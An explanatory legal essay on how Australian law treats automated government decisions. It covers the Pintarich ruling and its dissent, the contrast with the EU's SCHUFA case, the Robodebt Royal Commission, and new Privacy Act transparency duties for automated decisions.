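In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept about $839,000, which it said included interest, by the end of January. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed a large amount of interest. An officer had generated the letter by entering details into a computer template, but hadn't decided to waive any interest.

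Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court disagreed. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so there was no decision. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

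Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that an authority shouldn't be able to disown what looks like a decision by pointing to what an official was or wasn't thinking. His view fits better with how people deal with governments, since the recipient of an official letter can't check what the sender was thinking. The majority's approach does have the advantage that a software error alone can't give away public money or grant a visa.

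Under a literal reading of the majority's test, a passport gate would never decide anything, because it has no mental process. Section 495A prevents that result for programs the minister has approved, but it may not help where an officer uses ordinary office software, as in *Pintarich*. If an officer sent a student a template letter wrongly stating that she could work full-time, the department might argue that neither a person nor an approved program had decided to allow it.

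The two Australian answers also differ from *SCHUFA*. In that case the Court of Justice asked what determined the outcome, and it was willing to call a score a decision. The *Pintarich* majority asked whether a person had reached a conclusion. A visa officer who copies a program's recommendation without reading the file would probably pass the Australian test, since she has reached a conclusion of some sort, but under the GDPR her involvement would be only token.

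Australia began to reconsider its approach after Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated income averaging to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear ways to seek review. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024.

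A narrower reform has already passed. Amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations, from 10 December 2026, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information the programs use. The duty covers programs that make decisions and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, so an authority can't avoid it by having a human make the final decision. But the duty applies only to general policies, so a refused applicant could learn that the department uses software for visas like hers and still not know whether a program or an officer refused her.
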